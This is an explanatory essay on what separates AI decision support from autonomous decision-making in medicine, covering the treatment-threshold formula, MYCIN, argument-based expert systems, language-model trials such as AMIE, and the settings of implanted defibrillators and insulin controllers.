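# From decision support to autonomous decisions: what an AI needs in order to choose

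## What separates a diagnosis from a decision

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. An autonomous decision system selects an option that takes effect without a person approving it first. Researchers have experimented with computer diagnosis since the 1960s, and advisory systems are now familiar in medicine. Better advice alone would not make these systems autonomous, because a correct diagnosis leaves open which treatment is worth having. They would also need a way to rank the options and someone's permission to act on the ranking.

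Localized prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the gland, illustrates the gap between a diagnosis and a decision. A 62-year-old man whose biopsy has just found it can have the prostate removed, have radiotherapy, or monitor the cancer with regular blood tests and be treated only if it advances. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 men in the United Kingdom with this diagnosis for a median of 15 years in the ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned each man to one of the three options. Prostate cancer killed 3.1% of the monitoring group, 2.2% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the radiotherapy group, differences small enough to be due to chance. The cancer spread to other parts of the body in 9.4% of the monitoring group, compared with 4.7% of the surgery group and 5.0% of the radiotherapy group.

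The treatments also caused harm. In *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment*, Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues found that 24% of the surgery group wore pads for urinary leakage by year 12, while the rate in the monitoring group stayed between 9% and 11%. At seven years, 30% of the monitoring group had erections firm enough for intercourse, compared with 18% of the surgery group, but by year 12 the rate had fallen to between 13% and 17% in every group. Most men in the radiotherapy group did not need pads, but 12% had faecal leakage, twice the rate in the other groups.

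Per hundred men, surgery instead of monitoring meant about five fewer with spreading cancer, about 13 more using pads at year 12, and 12 fewer capable of intercourse at year seven. The man may find the thought of spread unbearable and want the operation. His wife may read the same figures just as accurately and think the operation isn't worth its side effects, because his chance of dying of the disease is similar either way. Donovan and her team declined to set a cut-off for a meaningful side effect so that patients and clinicians could judge for themselves.

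The exact figures would differ for a man diagnosed today. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of low-risk disease, points out that ProtecT began without modern MRI assessment and relied mainly on one blood marker for monitoring. Even with newer figures, the couple would still have to weigh the options.

### The parts of a choice

This section distinguishes four terms that people run together in everyday speech. A diagnosis is a statement of what is probably the case, and it becomes diagnostic advice when it goes to a person who decides what to do about it. A recommendation ranks one option above the others and leaves the choice to someone else. A decision selects an option, and an action carries it out. Any of these can happen without the next. For example, patients turn down recommendations, and people decide on operations they never book.

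The philosophers Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) describe the middle of this sequence in much the same way. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, they treat deciding as selecting from a set of available options, and values as what ranks those options. In their example, a cook who values saving time ranks a sandwich above a risotto, while a cook with the same kitchen and ingredients who values a shared meal may rank the risotto higher.

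Classical decision theory turns this into a procedure. Fox and Krause (2013), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, which reworks a keynote address of 1991, quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's version of it. Put a probability on each uncertain thing. Put a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, on each consequence. Then take the option with the highest expected utility, which for any option is the sum

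EU(option) = Σ (probability of an outcome, given that option) × (utility of that outcome).

A choice has four parts: a list of options, a set of probabilities, a set of utilities and a rule for selecting. A diagnosis supplies only some of the probabilities. When an outcome has several aspects, such as length of life, continence and cost, its utility also depends on value weights, which are how much each aspect counts relative to the others.

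Fox and Krause doubted the utilities because pain and distress have no natural unit and what people care about usually has several dimensions. For example, a drug may be painless, cheap and available at home, while surgery succeeds more often but may make later life worse. They proposed software that builds arguments for and against each option and, in its simplest form, chooses the option with the best ratio of pros to cons. This avoids asking anyone for a number, but giving every argument the same weight is still a choice of value weights, though an odd one. A harder problem is that some options may not be comparable on any common scale, and changing the selection rule does not solve it.

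### The treatment threshold

In the 1970s the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied expected utility to one of the plainest choices in medicine: treat, or leave alone, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which needs only school algebra. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. There are four possible results, each with its own utility:

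- U₁: the patient is sick and gets the treatment
- U₂: the patient is healthy and gets the treatment
- U₃: the patient is sick and goes without
- U₄: the patient is healthy and goes without

The expected utilities of the two options are then

EU(treat) = p·U₁ + (1 − p)·U₂

EU(do not treat) = p·U₃ + (1 − p)·U₄

Write B for U₁ − U₃, the benefit of treating someone who is sick, and H for U₄ − U₂, the harm of treating someone who is not. Subtracting the lower line from the upper leaves p·B − (1 − p)·H. Treatment is the better option when that difference is above zero, which happens when

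p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating.

Suppose a doctor, or a program, puts the probability of disease at 20%. If the benefit of treating a sick patient (B) is 9 and the harm of treating a healthy one (H) is 1, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the patient should be treated. If B is 7 and H is 3, the threshold is 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, and the same patient should not be treated. Of 100 such patients, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. With the first values, treating them all produces 20 × 9 = 180 in benefit and 80 × 1 = 80 in harm, a net gain of 100. With the second, it produces 140 in benefit and 240 in harm, a net loss of 100. The facts about the patients are the same in both cases, and a more accurate diagnosis would not determine which values to use.

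The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio implied by a threshold. A doctor who treats everyone above 10% is acting as if the benefit to one sick patient were worth the harm to nine healthy ones. If clinicians treat whenever a software alert fires, and the alert fires at 10%, they are applying the same nine-to-one ratio, even if the development team never discussed it.

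Pauker and Kassirer later added testing as an option. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two cut-offs, one between withholding treatment and testing, the other between testing and treating straight away. Both depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. The list of options matters as much as the numbers, because a program limited to "treat" and "do not treat" cannot select a test.

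The model has limits. It requires probability and utility to be independent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show where that fails. People who have had a clot in a deep vein take blood thinners for three to six months, and after that the question is whether to go on. The thing to prevent is another clot, and doctors diagnose recurrent disease by finding one. Counting the new clot as the disease and again as the bad outcome would count it twice. Their repair is to treat the underlying disease as certain and work out a threshold for the risk of recurrence instead:

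threshold = (weight on treatment harm × risk of treatment harm) / share of recurrences that treatment prevents.

They also add that weight, because the original model left the decision-maker's values implicit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the drug causes serious bleeding in 8% of patients and prevents 80% of recurrences. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should continue the drug if their recurrence risk is above 10%, and one who thinks a bleed is twice as bad should continue only if it is above 20%. At a risk of 15%, only the first should continue. Many guidelines label a 15% risk over five years "intermediate" and anything above 30% "high", and Djulbegovic and colleagues remark that it is unclear how these cutoffs were calculated.

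### Where the utilities come from

The obvious way to get B and H is to ask people. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years of good health would be worth as much to them as a longer period with some condition. Someone who values eight healthy years the same as ten years with the condition has given it a utility of 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the condition for certain and a bet that brings normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good, and that p is the utility.

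These interviews take time, and the answers shift with the wording of the question. Health services therefore often use averages from population surveys. An average can be right for planning a screening programme and still misdescribe the man with the biopsy result or his wife.

The right decision also depends on whom you ask. Yu and colleagues describe a healthy 14-year-old boy who is short, though not extremely so, and whose parents are considering growth hormone. His doctor may weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against the likelihood of little or no extra height. The boy may feel that even a possible two centimetres is worth it. Whoever pays for the drug may disagree with both. In this case, people can also disagree about the diagnosis. The boy's hormone level peaks at 8 in a standard test, which is below the American cut-off of 10 for a normal result but above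 the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries. Diagnosis and decision are different, but they aren't fully separate, because people set diagnostic cut-offs partly with treatment in mind.

A language model can be prompted to take any of these sides. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a researcher who gave GPT-4 a similar case. Given the same facts, the model recommended treatment when prompted to answer as a specialist in children's hormones, but produced a scientific rationale for refusing to pay when prompted to answer as an insurer's representative.

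Models still apply a ranking when the role is left out. In a small pilot reported in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models, all since superseded, two case descriptions with no patient preferences and had each model rate how aggressive its own recommendation was from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Two cases and self-assigned scores are weak evidence of how any of these models would behave in a clinic, but they suggest that a recommendation includes some default balance of benefit against harm, and that this balance can depend on which company's model the hospital bought.

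### Four stages that a machine can take over

Aviation engineers met a version of this problem before doctors did. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing a function that a person used to do. This definition applies to one function at a time, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole cockpit or clinic is automatic.

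The standard division of functions comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set the level of automation for each stage independently, from fully manual to fully automatic. An ordinary infusion pump delivers a drug at a rate that a nurse has chosen, so it automates carrying out the action but not selecting it. Software that reads a scan and reports a probable tumour automates the analysis but neither of the later stages.

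A system can stop between analysis and selection because the two need different things. Analysis needs data on how findings relate to diseases, and more data generally improves it. Selection also needs B and H, which can't be found in scans, however many there are. Biopsy results can show that a program's estimate of 20% was badly calibrated, but no laboratory test can show that nine to one was the wrong ratio, although patients' regret about their treatment may be a hint. Acting on a selection also requires a means of acting, such as a pump or the power to prescribe, and permission to use it. Once a system has that permission, a bad ranking reaches the patient without a person in between who might have caught it.

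Fox and Krause noticed that the theory of their day left out this last step. Decision aids had knowledgeable users to supervise them, so nobody had needed to say what a machine would require without such users. By Fox and Krause's standard, an autonomous decision maker must pose questions about its surroundings and goals as well as answer them. They cite HOMER, a simulated submersible ordered to fetch a package from a pier, which has to notice a ship across its course, work out what that implies and plan again. Many systems that act without prior approval only answer one question that a designer framed years earlier, but they are still autonomous decision systems.

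Human approval can also become a formality. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and they wanted designers to consider effects such as complacency and loss of skill. If a doctor approves every recommendation without reading it, the software's ranking determines the decisions, even though the doctor is still officially the decision-maker.

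### Three claims about what choosing requires

The simplest claim is that a machine can choose by arithmetic if it has good probabilities, a list of options and value weights set by people.

A rival claim is that choosing requires emotion or something like it, an internal signal that marks options as good or bad. The best-known case cited for it is Elliot, a patient who still reasoned well after a brain injury but made bad choices.

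According to a third claim, some choices should stay with people whatever the machine can do.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt's account of values shows where the claim about weights and the claim about emotion differ. Pitt, whom Swoboda and Lauwaert discuss at length, held that a value both ranks states of affairs and motivates someone to bring about the preferred one. He concluded that a bridge has no values, since it decides nothing. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that artificial agents do decide, and that deciding presupposes a ranking. Their reply establishes that such agents need a ranking, but leaves open whether they also need some counterpart of the motivation or just a line of code that executes the top-ranked option.

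Evidence can bear on the dispute over whether choosing requires emotion. The requirement would be less plausible if a system chose well from weights alone, with no evaluative signal of its own, and more plausible if a system with all its weights still chose badly or could not choose at all. The claim that some choices belong to people is about authority, so even a machine with a perfect record would not refute it.

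## Medical advisers, from expert systems to language models

Computer programs have suggested treatments, as well as diagnoses, for about fifty years. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, prompted a doctor for details of a patient with a serious bacterial infection, worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program whose knowledge consists of if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. It identified the organisms and chose the drugs in separate steps, both of which involved value judgements.

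### How MYCIN chose a drug

Most of MYCIN's rules had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 for how strongly the evidence counted against or for a conclusion. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives the example of a rod-shaped organism that grows in air and tests negative on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory test. The rule concludes, with a factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*. When two rules with factors X and Y both supported a conclusion, MYCIN combined them as

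X + Y(1 − X)

so that 0.8 and 0.4 made 0.88. When one factor was positive and the other negative, the formula was

(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|).

A contrary rule with a factor of −0.5 would therefore reduce 0.88 to 0.38/0.5, or 0.76. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account by members of the project, the team adopted this second formula in about 1977 because simple subtraction had let one contrary rule cancel eight or nine supporting ones. Subtracting 0.8 from strong support of 0.999, for example, left 0.199, and MYCIN treated any conclusion below 0.2 as unknown.

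Certainty factors aren't probabilities, though they look like them. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that their original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. MYCIN's developers also acknowledged that most certainty factors combined probability with harms and benefits. For example, several kinds of organism can infect a patient with burns, but MYCIN's rule for burns singled out *Pseudomonas*, which often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw a high score for *Pseudomonas* couldn't tell how much of it reflected likelihood and how much reflected the specialists' fear of missing it.

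Once MYCIN had its list of organisms, a separate procedure chose the drugs. The list included the most likely organisms and some less likely ones that would make a real difference to treatment, as a sample consultation in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* shows. For each organism, MYCIN looked up how often samples at Stanford's hospital had been sensitive to each drug. For *Pseudomonas*, the figure was 0.96 for colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, and 0.65 for carbenicillin. MYCIN treated drugs within 0.05 of each other as equal and broke ties using the specialists' ranking from 1 to 10, which reflected factors such as a drug's tendency to cause allergies. This put gentamicin first. The program then looked for drugs that would cover more than one organism and checked for reasons not to use them. For example, it ruled out tetracycline for young children, whose teeth and bones are still developing.

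One of these checks reserved gentamicin for *Pseudomonas* and two other organisms, unless the patient was too sick to risk a related drug while waiting for laboratory results. Holding a drug back mostly benefits later patients, and the specialists had decided how sick the current patient must be for that patient's needs to come first.

The ranking is easier to see in a later version. As Clancey explains in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, the program sorted the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices and then tried combinations in a fixed order:

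- one first-choice drug
- two first-choice drugs
- a first choice and a second choice
- a first choice and a third choice

The program recommended the first combination that covered all the most likely organisms, had no two drugs from the same class and passed the checks for factors such as allergies and pregnancy. The order in which it tried combinations ranked them as a utility function would, but without assigning utilities. Someone on the project had to decide that two first-choice drugs should come before a first choice and a second choice, and the same order applied to every patient.

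The doctor still had to notice that the patient was ill, take cultures, start the program and answer its questions, some of which called for judgement, such as whether an earlier dose had been "adequate". The doctor also had to prescribe any treatment before the patient received it. A doctor who disliked MYCIN's recommendation could request another, or type in a different set of drugs and compare the two.

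In 1979 Clancey and his colleague Greg Cooper tested how much the certainty factors mattered by rounding them more and more coarsely and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the treatment changed less often because a single antibiotic covers many organisms. Ten cases is a small sample, and other treatments, such as surgery, rarely work if the diagnosis is wrong.

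### Arguments instead of numbers

Fox and Krause, who worked at a cancer research laboratory in London, thought programs could often do without such numbers. Their main evidence was a comparison that Fox and two colleagues had published in 1980, which used the records of about 400 patients reliably diagnosed with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each condition from the patient's symptoms. The other used rules without numbers, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer", and picked the condition with the best ratio of pros to cons. Both programs were right about 70% of the time, but the one with simple rules needed only half the symptom data. Fox and Krause point out that diagnosis from the patient's history alone is often much less accurate than this in gastrointestinal medicine.

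The programs could be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In a simulation by T. Chard that Fox and Krause cite, a purely symbolic program differed from a probabilistic one only on diagnoses with a prior probability of 3% or less. Missing these would barely affect a diagnostic score, but it could matter a great deal for treatment. By the threshold formula, a disease with a probability of 3% is worth treating if the benefit to a sick patient is more than about 32 times the harm to a healthy one. That ratio is plausible when the disease can kill within days and the treatment is a course of antibiotics.

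Fox and Krause called their general method argumentation. Each argument about a diagnosis records its grounds, meaning the facts and theories behind it, along with one of four signs: it supports the diagnosis, opposes it, confirms it or eliminates it. The program then sorts the diagnoses with four rules:

- A diagnosis is **conceivable** if no argument eliminates it.
- It is **possible** if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
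- It is **plausible** if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is **confirmed** if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

Suppose a 70-year-old man has lost weight and has pain in his upper abdomen that eases when he eats. A surgeon removed his gallbladder ten years ago. With an invented set of arguments, the rules would sort three diagnoses like this:

| Diagnosis | For | Against | Result |
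|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach cancer | Age and weight loss support it | Nothing | Plausible |
| Duodenal ulcer | Relief after eating supports it | Weight loss opposes it | Possible |
| Inflamed gallbladder | The site of the pain supports it | The earlier operation eliminates it | Not conceivable |

If a biopsy then finds cancer cells in the stomach, that finding is an argument that confirms the cancer. The gallbladder diagnosis fails the condition that all the other classes depend on, so no number of supporting arguments could reinstate it.

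Fox and Krause admitted that the categories are coarse. An ulcer with five arguments for it and one against is only "possible", and so is a disease with one of each, even though counting the arguments would rank the ulcer far higher. They thought this was good enough for the Oxford System of Medicine, their decision aid for general practice, and that finer numerical distinctions would often give "illusory precision" when statistics were scarce. Because the program keeps the grounds for its conclusions, a doctor can inspect them, and the program can withdraw a conclusion if a fact behind it turns out to be wrong.

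None of this settles what to do for the man with plausible stomach cancer. Fox and Krause worried that pain and distress have no natural unit, and they doubted numerical values even where a scale seems to exist. For example, the price of a treatment is objective, but it is unclear how the price relates to how much the money matters to the person paying. They also wanted to keep obligations, duties and preferences distinct, because a single number would blur them together. They planned to build separate arguments from principles about what must be done and what ought to be done, but their 1991 paper has worked-out rules only for belief, not for value.

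MYCIN's fixed order of drug combinations partly answers their doubts, since it ranked options without measuring anyone's distress. It worked because the specialists could foresee the kinds of choices that would come up. A system that faces unfamiliar choices would need a way to extend the ranking, or a person to ask.

### What the user had been doing

Lindley's procedure for maximising expected utility starts when someone already has a question and a list of options. MYCIN started when a doctor sat down at a terminal. Both left the framing of the question to a knowledgeable user. Fox and Krause considered this a serious omission and set out what a machine would have to do on its own:

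- **Notice that a decision is due.** For example, an abnormal finding with no known cause could trigger a diagnosis.
- **Hold explicit goals**, so that the program can work out what it needs to know or do to achieve them.
- **Generate options** as information comes in, for example by proposing the possible causes of a symptom as candidate diagnoses.
- **Question its own framing.** If the patient turns out to be taking a drug that can cause the abnormal finding, the program should revise the links it has drawn between findings and diseases.
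- **Know when to stop.** The search for a diagnosis can end when an argument confirms a cause.

The stopping rule suits diagnosis better than treatment, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer but nothing can confirm that surgery is the right choice for a particular man. A program choosing treatment would have to stop on other grounds, such as the harm from further delay. Fox and Krause defined an autonomous agent as one that can set goals as well as achieve them, but a hospital would presumably want to set at least the main goals itself. Their list does not include permission to act.

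They thought reflection, a program's ability to reason about its own beliefs, goals and decisions, was perhaps the hardest problem in the field. They were putting most of their own effort into systems that advise.

### Choosing care after the diagnosis

Doctors now use the term management reasoning for choosing what to do about a patient's condition, including tests, treatment, follow-up and deliberate waiting. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in a hospital patient's upper lung. Such a nodule has a high chance of being cancer, but the best next step can differ between patients even if that chance is the same. An immediate biopsy might be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, while a patient with reliable follow-up could have it later. Someone reluctant to have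 an invasive procedure might have a PET scan instead, and someone with a short life expectancy might just have repeat imaging.

Goh and colleagues tested whether a language model helps with such choices. They randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either their usual reference sources or those sources plus OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. Each doctor had an hour to complete up to five written cases. Five experts had agreed on a marking scheme for each case that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, and the graders didn't know which group an answer came from.

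The doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it averaged 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors who used GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it, though this figure comes from only 25 runs.

The scores don't correspond to a pass mark, because no doctor would be expected to mention everything in the scheme. The scheme didn't penalise wrong answers, and GPT-4 tends to write at length. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors who used it may have scored higher by writing more. A long answer about the lung nodule might earn points for several reasonable plans, even though the patient can follow only one. The trial is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 helps doctors think of relevant considerations than that it helps them weigh them correctly.

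An earlier trial by Goh's group had a different result for diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trials used different tasks and marking schemes, which *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns could explain the contrast, so they don't establish that language models help more with decisions than with diagnoses.

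### AMIE and the 1991 list

AMIE, a research system from Google, plans care over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two language-model agents. One talks to the patient and keeps a running summary, a list of likely diagnoses and the current plan. The other searches clinical guidelines, writes goals for the case, drafts four plans and merges them into one that cites the source documents for each recommendation. The designers aimed to keep this planning under a minute so that it could keep up with the conversation.

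One study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played the patients over text chat, and three specialists rated each management plan without knowing whether it came from AMIE or a doctor. They judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit, compared with 72% for the doctors. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The largest gap was in precision, such as naming a drug, its dose and how long to take it. At the first visit, AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough in 96% of cases, compared with 62% for the doctors.

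Some features of the study favoured AMIE. The cases followed UK guidelines, which AMIE searches automatically. The doctors practised in Canada and India and may not have known these guidelines well, although they could read them without a time limit after each consultation. AMIE was less impressive on a separate test of drug knowledge. With reference material available, it answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for the doctors. The questions were deliberately difficult, but it would be worrying to let a system with these scores prescribe without a pharmacist to check it. Liévin and colleagues say AMIE isn't ready for clinical care.

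The cases also had definitive answers, which made them easier to score but left out much of what makes management hard. When a case has one right plan, the value weights are already settled, so the study can't show how AMIE would advise the couple who disagreed about prostate surgery.

AMIE meets several of Fox and Krause's requirements. It generates options more freely than MYCIN, which drew them from fixed drug lists. It writes explicit goals for each patient, although its developers chose the larger goal of planning care in line with guidelines. It also decides when to stop, by checking before each reply whether to continue the conversation or end it.

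AMIE only partly meets the requirement to notice that a decision is due. It can revise a plan when a test result arrives and recommend a follow-up appointment, but the researchers had fixed the number of visits, and every case began with a patient who had already come for help. GPT-4 did even less of this in the trial by Goh and colleagues, because the researchers wrote the questions.

The requirement with the weakest evidence is that the AI question its own framing. AMIE checks its draft replies against a set of criteria, and comparing four plans may expose a bad assumption in one of them, but all four could share the same mistaken picture of the patient. Liévin and colleagues warn of hidden errors in AMIE's written reasoning, though they didn't measure these systematically. They suggest adding components to criticise the reasoning as it is produced.

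More recent models may need less of this structure. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. When the researchers gave a similar structure to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its simulated consultations improved little or not at all in automated tests.

A better model still needs a source for its ranking, and AMIE's comes largely from the guidelines. Liévin and colleagues present this as an advantage because a clinic in a poorer country could replace the UK guidelines with the World Health Organization's, and a health system could revise them during a drug shortage. They also note that experienced doctors depart from guidelines more often than novices do. A guideline, like a survey average, may not suit an individual patient. If the clinic switches guidelines, AMIE may recommend a different treatment for the same patient with the same diagnosis.

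## Implanted defibrillators and automated insulin pumps

AMIE's plans take effect only if a doctor acts on them. An implanted defibrillator, a battery-powered device with a wire to the heart, gives its owner a powerful electric shock without anyone's approval, since the owner may be unconscious within seconds. Automated insulin pumps, which people with diabetes wear on the body, make much smaller decisions all day and night. Both are autonomous decision systems that run on settings people chose beforehand. They have nothing like emotion, so they are a test of whether value weights set in advance are enough for making autonomous decisions.

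### How a defibrillator chooses

The deadliest rhythm a defibrillator treats is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast but organised rhythm from the same chambers, is harder to judge because it can kill but can also stop by itself. Rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers can be just as fast but seldom need a shock.

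A typical device works through five steps:

1. It measures the interval between heartbeats. An interval of 0.3 seconds means a rate of 200 beats a minute.
2. It compares the rate with one or more cut-offs that a doctor has programmed. Below the lowest cut-off, it gives no treatment.
3. It waits until the fast rhythm has lasted for a programmed time or number of beats.
4. It checks for signs that the rhythm comes from the upper chambers, in which case it holds back.
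5. It treats the rhythm, often with a burst of rapid pacing pulses first and then, if those fail, with a shock.

*Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* explains that doctors can reduce needless shocks by adjusting the heart-rate cut-off and the wait before treatment, the pacing, or the checks on where the rhythm comes from. The cut-off involves the plainest value judgement, because lowering it means fewer missed arrhythmias but more needless shocks. If one patient has ventricular tachycardia at 185 beats a minute and another has a harmless rhythm at the same rate, a device with a cut-off of 170 may treat both, while one with a cut-off of 200 will treat neither.

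A longer wait involves a similar trade-off. It gives the rhythm time to stop, but leaves a person with a dangerous rhythm untreated for longer. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a randomised trial, ADVANCE III, that compared a wait of 18 fast intervals out of 24 with a wait of 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. The patients whose devices waited longer had fewer needless shocks and were no more likely to faint.

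Better detection can make the cut-off matter less. Some defibrillators have a second wire that senses the heart's upper chambers, which helps identify where a rhythm started. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber*, a later analysis of the OPTION trial, compared how many patients had needless shocks at rates above 170 and above 200 beats per minute. Significantly fewer patients had them at the higher cut-off with one-wire devices, but the cut-off made no difference with two-wire devices.

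### What MADIT-RIT found

Doctors used to believe that devices needed low cut-offs and short waits to prevent sudden death, even if this meant more needless shocks, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. The PREPARE study, an early challenge to this view, gave 700 patients more lenient settings. In the first year, 9% of them received a shock, compared with 17% of patients with more aggressive settings, and *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports no increase in fainting from arrhythmias. But the comparison patients came from earlier trials and may have differed in other ways.

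MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, removed that doubt by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three kinds of programming. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* gives the settings for the two new kinds. In the high-rate group, devices treated only rhythms of 200 beats a minute or more, after 2.5 seconds. In the delayed-therapy group, devices waited 60 seconds at rates of 170 to 199 and 12 seconds at 200 to 249. The third group had conventional programming, which treated rhythms of 170 or more after a much shorter wait than in the delayed-therapy group.

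Compared with the conventional group, the high-rate group had needless treatment at about a fifth of the rate (hazard ratio 0.21) and died at less than half the rate (hazard ratio 0.45). Delayed therapy also greatly reduced needless treatment.

The result for deaths is less certain than the result for needless treatment. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, a news report on the trial, the investigators suggested that fewer needless shocks might have reduced damage to the heart, but cautioned that the number of deaths was small. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), describes the findings as hypothesis-generating and raises the possibility that the pacing bursts also did harm. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, patients who received needless shocks had twice the risk of death, though sicker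 hearts may have produced more of the rhythms that set off shocks.

The high-rate group had fewer needless shocks and fewer deaths, so choosing between these settings apparently didn't involve the trade-off that doctors had assumed. A doctor who cared only about survival and one who cared mainly about sparing patients pain could choose the same programming without changing their values. In terms of the threshold formula, the trial lowered the estimated benefit of treating slower rhythms, since many of them seem to stop by themselves, and it may have raised the estimated harm of treating them needlessly.

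The trade-off may return at higher cut-offs. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. Each year, 3.5% of them received treatment they needed and 2% received treatment they didn't. Untreated ventricular arrhythmias between 170 and 220 caused symptoms in 1.9% of patients, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. Whether fewer shocks justify those symptoms again depends on how much weight each is given.

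### Current programming

International guidance now favours programming defibrillators to wait rather than to detect quickly. A 2015 expert statement made 32 graded recommendations on programming and testing, with an appendix that translates them into each manufacturer's settings. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) updated it in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*. The cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who co-wrote the update, had already urged doctors to favour waiting in an editorial published with MADIT-RIT.

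The guidance aims to delay or avoid shocks for rhythms that stop by themselves. It is widely used in the West, but according to Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*, its value for Asian patients is less clear because they more often have other kinds of heart disease or have already survived a dangerous arrhythmia. For Japanese patients who have not had such an arrhythmia, *Improved outcomes of cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator* gives the advice that followed MADIT-RIT, which is that devices should pace and shock above a cut-off set between 200 and 250 beats a minute. From 170 up to that cut-off, they should either wait 60 seconds before treating or only record the rhythm.

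New guidance doesn't change the settings of defibrillators that are already implanted. Many more patients have a defibrillator programmed before these trials than receive a new one each year. These devices will keep the old balance between shocks and missed arrhythmias until someone reprograms them.

### How an insulin controller picks a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages nerves and blood vessels over years. Too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. In an automated system, a program uses readings from a glucose sensor under the skin to set the dose a pump delivers.

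Many research controllers use model predictive control, which forecasts the result of each possible dose and picks the best one. The controller in *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each possible series of doses. It scores each series by squaring the glucose's distance from a target and adding a penalty for departing from the patient's usual insulin rate. This score is utility with the sign reversed, so the controller picks the series with the lowest score. It gives only the first dose, then takes a new reading and repeats the process. Its target is 110 mg/dL by day and 125 at night, when low glucose is especially dangerous.

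A simpler cost function penalises only glucose outside a range of 70 to 180 mg/dL:

cost = w × (amount below 70)² + (amount above 180)²

The weight w is how much a low counts relative to a high. Suppose the controller has to choose between two doses, neither of which will keep the patient in range:

| | Dose A | Dose B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast glucose | 60 mg/dL | 200 mg/dL |
| Distance outside the range | 10 below | 20 above |
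| Cost if w = 1 | 100 | 400 |
| Cost if w = 10 | 1,000 | 400 |

With equal weights the controller picks dose A, and if lows count ten times as much it picks dose B. The choice changes when w, the weight on lows, passes 4. As with the treatment threshold, better data wouldn't determine what that weight should be.

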